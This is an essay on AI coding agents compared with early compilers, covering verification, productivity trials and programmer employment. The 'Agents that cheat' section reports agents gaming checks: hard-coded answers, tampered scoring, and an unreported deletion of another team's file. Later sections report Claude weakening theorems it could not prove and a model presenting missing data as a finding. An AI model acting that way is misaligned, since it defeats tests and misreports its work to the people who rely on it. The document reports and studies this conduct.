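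Surveys suggest that many developers neither trust generated code nor consistently check it. With compilers, programmers came to trust the output before they stopped checking it. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46 per cent of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33 per cent trusted it. Sonar, another seller of code-checking tools, reported in January 2026 that 96 per cent of the developers it surveyed did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48 per cent always checked it before adding it to a project. The rest may check most of the time.

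### Agents that cheat

Suppose an agent has to write the payroll calculation, and the only test is that 37.5 hours at $2.45 comes to $91.88. It could pass with this:

```
def gross_pay(hours, rate):
    return 91.88
```

Researchers call it reward hacking, or cheating, when an agent satisfies the check without doing the job. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists hard-coding answers to programming tasks and searching online for existing solutions among the known examples. It uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying that the agent intends to deceive.

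The security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios took place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

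OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios, so the rates in everyday programming could be higher or lower. But the rates differ so much between models that trust in one model's code should not carry over to another's.

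Asking the agent afterwards what it did is a poor safeguard. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes AISI's tests of five leading models on computer-security tasks. All five took forbidden shortcuts, and when asked about it, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

Compilers have no counterpart to this. The people who write a compiler can cheat, as Thompson showed with his login program, but a compiler that has not been tampered with does not work towards passing its user's tests. Its errors do not depend on what those tests cover, so a test has a fair chance of finding them. An agent working to make a set of tests pass may leave its errors in the places the tests do not cover.

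### Tests and second opinions

Agents write competent tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) used four methods to compare tests written by Claude, mostly from the Extractor project, with tests written by people, and found them about equally good. The researchers saw such tests mainly as a way to catch later changes that break a program's intended behaviour.

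But tests written by the same agent can contain the same mistakes as its code. If the agent treats blank cards as zero, it will write a test that expects 26, and the test will pass. Somebody who knows what the average is for has to check the expected answer.

Even established tests accept faulty programs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) examined 20,375 submitted solutions to programming problems. OpenAI's agent Codex, given only each problem and one correct solution, looked for inputs that would expose errors. It found 589 faulty programs that the official tests had accepted, or 2.9 per cent of those examined. Five tools together found at least 906.

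Codex on its own therefore missed more than a third of the faulty programs that the five tools found between them. This is a good reason to have a different model review the code, since a second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes. If two reviewers each miss 10 errors in 100, both will miss about one of the same errors if their mistakes are unrelated, but all 10 if their mistakes are identical. These programs also came with a clear statement of the problem and a correct solution to compare against, neither of which a reviewer of the payroll program would have.

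### A C compiler written by agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment in early 2026 that tested how far agents could get with good checks and very little supervision. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three processor families, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

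Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback for the agents. He found that the check on their work had to be nearly perfect, or they would solve the wrong problem. Linux was particularly difficult. It is one huge program, so all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler. If Linux then failed to run, the new compiler had mishandled at least one of its files, and the agents could narrow down which.

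The compiler had serious limits. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisation turned off, and it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Towards the end of the project, new features and repairs often broke existing features. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created LLVM, called it a milestone but thought several design choices aimed at passing tests rather than solving the general problem, and expected the compiler to do badly outside its test suite.

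Regehr (2026), whose research group produced the random testers Csmith and YARPGen, soon reported in *claude c compiler* that the compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Many of the faults were elementary. For example, negating an unsigned 8 in C should give 4,294,967,288 on a typical machine, because unsigned numbers wrap around instead of going below zero, but the compiler could treat the result as −8. Regehr compared such faults to the mistakes of someone who had written a C compiler without reading the standard carefully.

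Regehr then gave Codex each fault with a short program that triggered it. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more miscompilations. Lattner's worry was therefore only partly right, since 11 repairs would hardly have been enough if the agents had built the compiler around its original tests. But the random programs use only part of C, and Regehr was sure that other faults remained.

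Passing 200,000 tests also falls far short of Pike's standard. It suggests, with 95 per cent confidence, that the compiler fails on fewer than about 1 in 67,000 programs of that kind. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion with the same confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure.

The agents had help that most software projects lack. The C standard defines what each program means, people have spent decades writing test suites for it, and the agents could check their results against GCC's. A team writing payroll software has no program known to be correct to check against, unless it is replacing an old system.

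### What a proof leaves to trust

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler for a small language similar to FORTRAN. Claude wrote the compiler and its proofs in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. It used Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Rinard did not read the parts of the compiler that the proofs covered.

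The main theorems guarantee that the assembly program can only do what the source program permits. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy them, so another theorem guarantees that the compiler produces an assembly program for every well-formed source program. Anyone relying on the proofs has to notice that this second theorem is needed, because the proofs of the main theorems would be valid without it.

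Axon handles optimisation differently, without a proof that its optimisations are always correct. Each time an optimisation changes a program, it must also produce a certificate, a detailed argument that the new version behaves like the old one. A checker that has itself been proved correct examines the certificate. If the checker rejects it, the compiler continues without the change, so a faulty optimisation can make a program slower but not wrong. For example, one early optimisation assumed that if a loop set a variable to a constant, the variable kept that value throughout the loop. This was false when a loop set the same variable to several different constants, and the checker rejected the certificate.

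The compiler has about 38,000 lines, about 31,000 of them theorems and their proofs. Trust in it depends on a much smaller part: about 200 lines that define the source language, 500 that describe the processor's instructions, and roughly 1,200 that read source programs and print the assembly code. Rinard looked through these lines and thought them broadly plausible, but did not audit them rigorously.

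Someone also has to read the theorem statements, because Lean will accept a valid proof of a theorem weaker than the one intended. When a proof became difficult, Claude sometimes weakened the theorem, added an assumption, or left part of it unproved and explained why that was acceptable.

The unproved parts did contain errors. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested the description of the processor by running short random sequences of instructions on a real machine and comparing the results with those worked out from the description. Of 8,200 sequences, 82 per cent exposed a fault, although the compiler's 24 benchmark programs had already run correctly. For instance, the description compared fractional numbers as if they were integers, which reversed the order of negative ones. The code that printed assembly instructions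 sometimes named the wrong register.

Claude removed all these faults with five repairs, which cost about $19 in total, and testing another 4,600 sequences revealed no more. Rinard took this as evidence that the agent had not cheated by fitting the compiler to its benchmarks, because a compiler fitted that way would have needed more than a few local repairs. The proofs had been valid, but for a processor that differed from the physical one.

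A proof about an ordinary program may also fail to hold once the program is compiled, because the compiler may have bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that audiences repeatedly raised this problem about a tool that proved properties of programs for graphics processors. The tool's developers later tested the compilers for such programs and found more than 50 bugs.

Most software is also harder to specify than a compiler. Experts broadly agree on what a small programming language should mean, and Axon's definition fits on a few pages. A payroll specification has to cover rounding, overtime, blank cards and whatever happens at CHECK-CARD, and only the payroll office knows some of the answers. If the specification requires only that pay equal hours times rate, rounded to the nearest cent, Lean will accept a proof for a program that leaves out overtime. An agent can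 draft a fuller specification. A manager still has to read it, but a line such as "a blank card counts as zero hours" is easier to check than the Python code.

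## How much work do language models save programmers?

Checking a program takes time, even if the programmer checks only a line of its specification, and that reduces whatever time a model saves by writing the code. Estimates of the net saving range from a 45-fold rise in code per engineer to a slowdown, in a trial where developers took longer with AI. As with the FORTRAN figures, much of this range comes from measuring different things.

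### Code volume at Anthropic

The largest figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) points out that the company does not explain what counts as a contribution.

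The share of code credited to AI can depend heavily on which code is counted. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that AI wrote 90 per cent of the company's code, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share at more like 50 per cent of merged lines, which are the lines engineers had added to the shared codebase. It suggested that the share would be closer to 90 per cent if the count included all useful code, such as scripts run only once. By mid-2026 the gap between the two measures was smaller. The Decoder reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of Anthropic's production code and, by the leadership's estimate, over 90 per cent of all its code, including scripts and experiments.

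The prospectus's two figures are also hard to reconcile. Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand. Forty-five times that is 4,500 lines. If Claude wrote exactly 90 per cent of them, the engineer wrote the other 450, four and a half times as many as in 2024. That is hard to believe, because Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing instead of typing. Claude's share would have to be about 98 per cent for the amount of hand-written code just to stay the same. Either "more than 90 per cent" is a considerable understatement, or the two figures measure different things.

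Code volume is a poor measure of output for the same reason that the number of machine instructions was in 1958. A FORTRAN statement produced about seven instructions on average, but writing it was not seven times as much work as writing one instruction. A model can write 200 lines where 20 would do. It also makes it worthwhile to produce some code that nobody would have paid a person to write. If output had really risen 45-fold, an engineer would have less than 11 minutes to specify, direct and check work that used to take an eight-hour day.

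Anthropic had already discounted an earlier, much smaller figure, that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity over quality. In a poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median respondent estimated about four times as much output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If both figures are right and apply to the same people, each unit of output took twice as much code as before. Code volume then apparently grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, but Anthropic's staff are unlikely to have become five times as productive in that time.

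### Randomised trials

The fourfold estimate has a different weakness, because Anthropic's staff can only guess how long the same work would have taken without Claude. A randomised trial can measure this. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for it, and recorded how long it took.

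The developers completed more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in an earlier METR trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less (the interval ran from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

The earlier trial, which used tools from February to June 2025, found that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's abstract. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, mostly using the code editor Cursor Pro and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to speed them up by 24 per cent, and afterwards still believed it had sped them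 up by 20 per cent.

Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown is a historical result. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution, because much of the current evidence is people's opinions of their own productivity. For example, VibecodedThis, in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers*, shows a METR chart from early 2026 in which technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. These estimates may be right, but the developers in the 2025 trial also sincerely believed theirs, and they were wrong.

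METR thinks its newer trial probably underestimated the time AI saves, because developers kept their best uses of AI out of it. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.

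A few such tasks can change the result greatly. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks, which take 5 hours each by hand and 4.8 hours with AI, and two of the 20-hour kind, which take 2 hours each with AI. If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial finds a saving of 4 per cent. Over all ten, the time falls from 80 hours to 42.4, a saving of 47 per cent. But 47 per cent could overstate the benefit, because without AI the developer might never have started the 20-hour tasks. If a task isn't worth 20 hours of work, the benefit of doing it in 2 hours with AI is less than the 18 hours the trial would count as saved.

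The trial had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thought that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it called the data very weak evidence for the size of any increase. It is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which some developers can use AI for all their work and others can't use it at all.

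Companies can avoid some of these recruitment problems by randomising access among their own staff. The largest such experiments began in 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, with 4,867 developers in total. Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues found that access to GitHub Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26 per cent, give or take about 20 points, and that less experienced developers gained more. They counted a task as complete when a developer submitted a batch of code for merging, so this too is partly a measure of volume. Copilot then mainly suggested how to continue the line or function a programmer was typing, so the result is little guide to the effect of agents that work alone for hours. Companies that now depend on agents would probably be reluctant to take them away from half their programmers for an experiment.

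### From code to delivered software

Saving time on coding may hardly change when users get the software. *Let's talk about LLMs* quotes an example from the chief executive of Tailscale, a networking company, in which Claude writes a change in 3 minutes instead of 30, but a colleague still takes 5 hours to review it. The total time falls by 8 per cent, from 330 minutes to 303. If the programmer spends the 27 minutes checking Claude's code before sending it for review, no time is saved.

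*Let's talk about LLMs* also summarises two industry reports on software delivery. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, found that teams using more AI delivered changes faster but less reliably, with more releases that needed immediate repair. It found no sign that the extra speed made the failures less harmful. Dubach concludes in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* that reviewers already have too much to read, so better reviewing tools would be more useful than additional code.

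CircleCI builds and tests software for other companies and keeps records of the results. Its 2026 report found little or no increase in throughput for most teams. Attempts to merge changes into a project's main version succeeded 70.8 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in over five years. CircleCI recommends 90 per cent. Teams also took 13 per cent longer to recover from a failure.

CircleCI calculated how much time a team could lose this way. A team that merges five changes a day will have one failure every two days at a 90 per cent success rate, and three every two days at 70 per cent. If each repair takes an hour, the extra failures take about 250 hours a year. For a team of five people who each work 2,000 hours a year, that is 2.5 per cent of their time, which would cancel part of a 4 per cent saving and little of an 18 per cent saving. The team loses more time if a failure stops everyone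 else from working. These figures also compare different years, and teams may have attempted more ambitious changes in the later year.

In 2025, Hao He and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison between open-source projects that adopted Cursor and similar projects that did not. Adoption greatly increased the number of lines added, but the increase faded within about two months, while the code remained more complex. Like the first METR trial, the study mostly reflects older models.

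### Failures on Epoch AI's own work

None of these studies shows whether a model could take over a whole piece of work. Epoch AI came closer in November 2026, when it tested six models on its own staff's tasks and graded the results by hand. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of the standard for employees and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. No model fully met the standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

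*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that an October round with slightly older models included 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes some of the failures. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. When Fable 5.1 designed a chart in Epoch's style, it included too much information, despite having many examples to follow. The models generally did better on clearly defined coding and data analysis than on open-ended work.

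A score of 82 per cent does not mean that the model saves 82 per cent of the labour. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82 per cent chance of meeting each. It would meet all ten in only 14 per cent of attempts. With a 65 per cent chance on each, it would do so in about 1 per cent, and to succeed half the time it would need about 93 per cent. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model can improve for a long time before anyone can delegate a task to it, and then become reliable fairly quickly. Fable 5.1 is already reliable enough at basic charts that Epoch partly automates making them. The model usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, so the group dropped the task from its test.

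Work that fails the test can still save time if the failure is quick to find. A designer sees at a glance that a chart is cluttered, but the researcher who receives the pilot experiment has to examine how the model set it up to discover that the main finding is false. That may take nearly as long as rerunning the experiment.

Results for freelance work are similar. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an agent's work on a complete project with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the index first appeared. The projects include architecture, animation and audio as well as web applications and data analysis, so the rate for programming alone could be quite different.

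### Does the compiler pattern recur?

FORTRAN appeared to save more when measured by lines of code than by the cost of a working program, and programs then grew larger. The present evidence on language models follows a similar pattern.

| | FORTRAN, 1957–58 | Language models, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 7 to 21 machine instructions per line written | 8 times, and later over 45 times, as much code per engineer at Anthropic |
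| Labour | About 6 to 1 in hours of coding on one job | 4 or 18 per cent less time per task in METR's trial; about 4 times the output by Anthropic staff's own estimate |
| Whole projects | 2½ to 1 in cost at General Motors | Little or no rise in throughput for most of CircleCI's teams |
| Amount of work | Workload at General Motors grew at least three times as fast | No good measure yet |

The order is suggestive, but the modern column combines very different organisations. Anthropic's engineers build the models and use them before anyone else, while CircleCI's figures cover teams that may use AI very little. Part of the gap between the second and third rows could come from who uses the tools and how well they use them. The METR trial is also older than the Anthropic figures, and agents have improved greatly since it began.

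It is not yet clear whether projects are growing. Some developers in METR's study said they attempted different types of task with agents. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed when they could use AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, but METR does not say in which direction. Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with some coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, which shows that the tools are spreading but not that individual projects are getting bigger. If projects do grow, the saving will become harder to measure, as Ryckman found at General Motors.

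### How high is the ceiling?

If a tool automates only coding, the saving depends on how much of a programmer's time coding takes. In a 2024 survey by the market researcher IDC, developers spent only 16 per cent of their time on application development. They spent the rest on tasks such as requirements, test cases, security and deployment. Even if coding took no time, 84 hours of every 100 would remain, and programmers would be 1.19 times as productive. Brooks's old rule that coding takes a sixth of a project gives almost the same maximum gain, 1.2 times. If coding took a third of the time, the maximum would be 1.5 times, and if it took half, 2 times.

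Compilers never designed, tested or debugged programs, but agents do all three. The ceiling then depends on the share of the work that agents take over, *a*, and on how many hours people spend directing and checking for each hour of work they hand over, *c*:

```
productivity = 1 / (1 - a + a x c)
```

Brooks's rule gave a third of a project to planning, a sixth to coding, and half to testing and debugging. If agents take over everything except planning, and people spend 12 minutes directing and checking them for every hour of work handed over (*c* = 0.2), a 100-hour project takes people 33.3 hours of planning and 13.3 hours of supervision, or 46.7 hours in all. Productivity rises by a factor of 2.1. The table gives this factor for other cases.

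| What agents take over | Share of the work | No checking | 12 minutes per hour | 30 minutes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1/6 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Coding, testing and debugging | 2/3 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| These and most planning | 9/10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Everything | All | No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Anthropic's fourfold estimate is impossible in the top row. To reach it, agents would have to do at least three-quarters of what Anthropic's staff used to do, even without any checking, and about 94 per cent with 12 minutes of checking per hour. So if the estimate is anywhere near right, Claude is already doing much more than coding at Anthropic. That may not be typical, since polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

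Agents can do long stretches of design, testing and debugging when the goal is clear. In MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with METR, they spend up to several weeks rebuilding existing programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best score so far is 56 per cent, according to *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). But the original program defines what the new one has to do, which removes much of the planning. Agents did worse on Epoch's own tasks, where they had to decide what mattered.

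The formula is based on fixed shares of work, but faster coding may change them. A payroll office unsure what it wants in a report could ask an agent for three working versions and choose one, instead of spending a week writing a specification. Some of the planning then becomes coding, which the agent does, and choosing between finished reports is quicker than imagining them.

Checking is harder to avoid. FORTRAN programmers delegated a fairly small part of their work to the compiler, but once they trusted it, they spent almost no time checking its translation. The more work agents take over, the more productivity depends on how much checking they need. If an hour of delegated work needs 12 minutes of attention, delegating all of a project instead of two-thirds raises productivity from 2.1 to 5.0. If it needs half an hour, productivity rises only from 1.5 to 2.0.

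## Are programmers' jobs following the earlier course?

Programmers' jobs multiplied after compilers cut the labour needed for each program, and falling hardware prices contributed a great deal to that growth. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of software developers in the United States has kept rising, but more slowly than before. Young people looking for a first programming job have done worse, and find fewer openings in 2026 than they would have four years earlier. In the 1960s, by contrast, employers were so short of programmers that they trained thousands from scratch.

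### Developers and programmers

American statistics still separate software developers, who design software, from computer programmers, who mostly write code to somebody else's design. The programmers' work is the easier of the two for a language model to take over. According to *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"*, each occupation had about 700,000 people in 2000. By 2019 there were 1.71 million developers and 425,000 programmers, so the number of programmers was falling well before language models could write useful code.

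| | Software developers | Computer programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 2024 | 1,693,800 | 121,200 |
| Median pay in 2024 | $133,080 | $98,670 |
| Median pay in 2025 | $135,980 | $100,390 |
| Official ten-year projection made in 2025 | +16% | −6% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, updated in August 2026, puts the number of developers in 2025 at 1,717,800, 1.4 per cent more than the 2024 figure in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The bureau now expects the number to grow by 10 per cent by 2035, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations. A year earlier, it expected growth of 16 per cent over ten years.

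The figure of 121,200 programmers comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*. The bureau's survey of employers gives lower but more recent numbers. Two websites that republish the survey show a fall of 16 per cent, from 109,870 programmers in 2024 (*Computer Programmers*) to 92,230 in the newest count (Wagedex). That is a loss of about 18,000 jobs, fewer than the 24,000 that developers gained. Some of the programmers no longer counted may have kept their jobs under a new title. Vault, a careers site, quotes the Labor Department's explanation that companies use AI and other tools to automate repetitive programming, and that developers have taken over some of the more skilled tasks.

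Other counts of developers are more encouraging. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) puts the total at 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. This is so far above the bureau's figure that the two must define the occupation differently, and their growth rates may not be comparable either. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) found that developers made up a larger share of the American population in 2025 than in 2021.

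Median pay rose by about 2 per cent for both occupations between 2024 and 2025, roughly in line with prices. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research group of the job site Indeed, reported that advertised wages for software work grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to December 2025.

### Vacancies

Vacancies have swung far more than employment. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) shows that advertisements for developers on Indeed more than doubled between early 2020 and 2022, then fell to 35 per cent below their early 2020 level by February 2025. By the summer of 2026 they had recovered by almost 15 per cent, while advertisements for all jobs had fallen by 7 per cent. Developer advertisements were still 27.5 per cent below their February 2020 level.

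The recovery began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Code, and Indeed Hiring Lab calls the timing "a coincidence that cannot be ignored". But senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the increase in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 per cent. Some of those employers may be hiring people to build AI products, not because programming has become cheaper. The recovery may also be over. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) concluded in November that demand for engineers had stalled, based on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies.

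*Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that job advertisements for beginners fell 27 per cent over four years, while senior developers' pay jumped. The comparison starts near the top of the 2022 boom, so it would show a fall even if hiring had only returned to normal.

Data from other countries are thinner. The job site Indeed found that software's share of all job advertisements had risen since early 2025 in most of the large developed economies it follows, with Germany and France the exceptions. That share can rise even when software advertisements fall, if other advertisements fall faster.

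### The payroll study

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent after November 2022 in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as it did in the rest. That gap was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. The difference came from hiring, since young workers did not leave or lose exposed jobs any faster than other jobs. Base pay hardly changed. According to Sivan,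 the first version of the study, from August 2025, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 20 per cent since October 2022.

It is unclear how far this applies outside ADP's customers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources agree much better for professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, with a gap of 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey.

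Education also complicates the result. By June 2026 the gap between those two fifths had reached 18 points, but it halves when the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or language models may be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

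Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) also found less hiring into junior roles, using American résumés and job advertisements. But Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect on employment or wages in Denmark, though coding agents were not yet in wide use in the period they studied.

### A slowdown specific to coding

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, covers workers of all ages in occupations where programming is an important skill. This broader group of about 5.7 million people includes database administrators and some scientists. Employment in the group grew by about 4.9 per cent a year from 2015 until ChatGPT's release, and by about 1 per cent a year afterwards.

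To check whether coders simply work in industries that ran into trouble, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would have been if each industry had kept the same proportion of them on its staff. If a bank's other staff grew by 2 per cent, for example, its coders would too. After ChatGPT's release, growth in the number of coders fell short of this benchmark by about 3 percentage points a year more than it had before. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto warn against saying that AI destroyed these jobs, because many of the people concerned will have found other work. The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When they made the group a quarter larger or smaller, about half of their estimates were no longer statistically significant.

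A slowdown like this can shut out beginners even if nobody loses a job. The official projections imply that about 78,000 developers will leave the occupation each year, according to Wagedex, or about 4.5 in every 100. At that rate, an occupation growing by 4.9 per cent a year has to recruit 9.4 people for every 100 it employs. If growth slows to 1 per cent, it has to recruit only 5.5, a fall of about two-fifths, even though employment is still rising. Beginners depend on recruitment and established developers mostly don't, so any slowdown would reduce the number of young developers, whatever its cause.

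Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Young workers' employment fell in the first group but not clearly in the second, a difference that a general slowdown does not easily explain.

### Rival explanations

Higher interest rates make it more expensive to fund software that will earn money only years later, and the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers that date the fall in hiring in exposed occupations to the months between those two events. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates did not change their result. But their measure of sensitivity mainly reflects industries that produce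 goods, so it may miss what happened at software companies. Their stronger argument is that the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall.

Pandemic hiring explains a good deal of the decline. Companies recruited heavily while people were living and working online, and an Indeed economist quoted by CIO Dive attributes part of the later slowdown in hiring to that overstaffing. In the payroll data, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations gained 13 points on those in the least exposed fifth by mid-2020 and have since lost 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain, which leaves 17 for other causes. Crane and Soto likewise found that total employment in industries with many coders is about where its pre-pandemic growth would have put it. But coders now make up a smaller share of workers in those industries than expected.

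A tax change also took effect in 2022, requiring American companies to deduct the cost of software development over five years instead of all in the year they paid for it. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers had no taxable profit under the old rule. Under the new one it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 it had already spent. Studies disagree about whether companies cut their research spending as a result. Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States in July 2025, which is another possible cause of the recovery in vacancies, besides Claude Code.

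The payroll results barely change when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. The tax rule therefore cannot explain the whole pattern across the economy, though it could still explain much of what happened to programmers.

There is the least evidence on offshoring, because none of these studies counts the jobs that companies moved abroad. Young workers also fell behind in jobs that are exposed to AI but cannot be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. This suggests that remote work and outsourcing do not fully explain the pattern across occupations, but programming is unusually easy to send abroad. The tax rule should have discouraged offshoring, since companies had to spread the cost of foreign development over 15 years.

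Employers' explanations for layoffs are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that companies blame AI for layoffs that have ordinary financial causes. The payments company Block cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic. New York State asks companies to report whether automation played a part in mass layoffs. By late May 2026 only one company had reported that it did, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, though companies have little to gain from reporting it.

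A survey of over 1,000 executives suggests that employers have so far cut staff more because of what they expect from AI than because of what it has done. Of those surveyed, 21 per cent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 per cent because of AI already in use. If the expected savings do not arrive, some of these employers will have to hire again.

### Will demand outrun the saving again?

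Bessen makes the optimistic case with American data on software output. Adjusted for prices, output has grown by about 9.3 per cent a year. Output per developer grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022, and by 6 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. The number of developer jobs grows when output grows faster than output per developer, as it has over two decades. Productivity has risen by 150 per cent since 2003 without reducing the number of jobs, so Bessen sees no reason why a further gain of 50 per cent should reduce it.

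The weakness in this argument is speed, because the 150 per cent took 22 years.

| Growth in output per developer | Change in jobs if software output grows 9.3% a year |
|---|---|
| 3.9% a year (2003–2022) | +5.2% a year |
| 6% a year (2022–2025) | +3.1% a year |
| 14.5% a year (50% in three years) | −4.5% a year |

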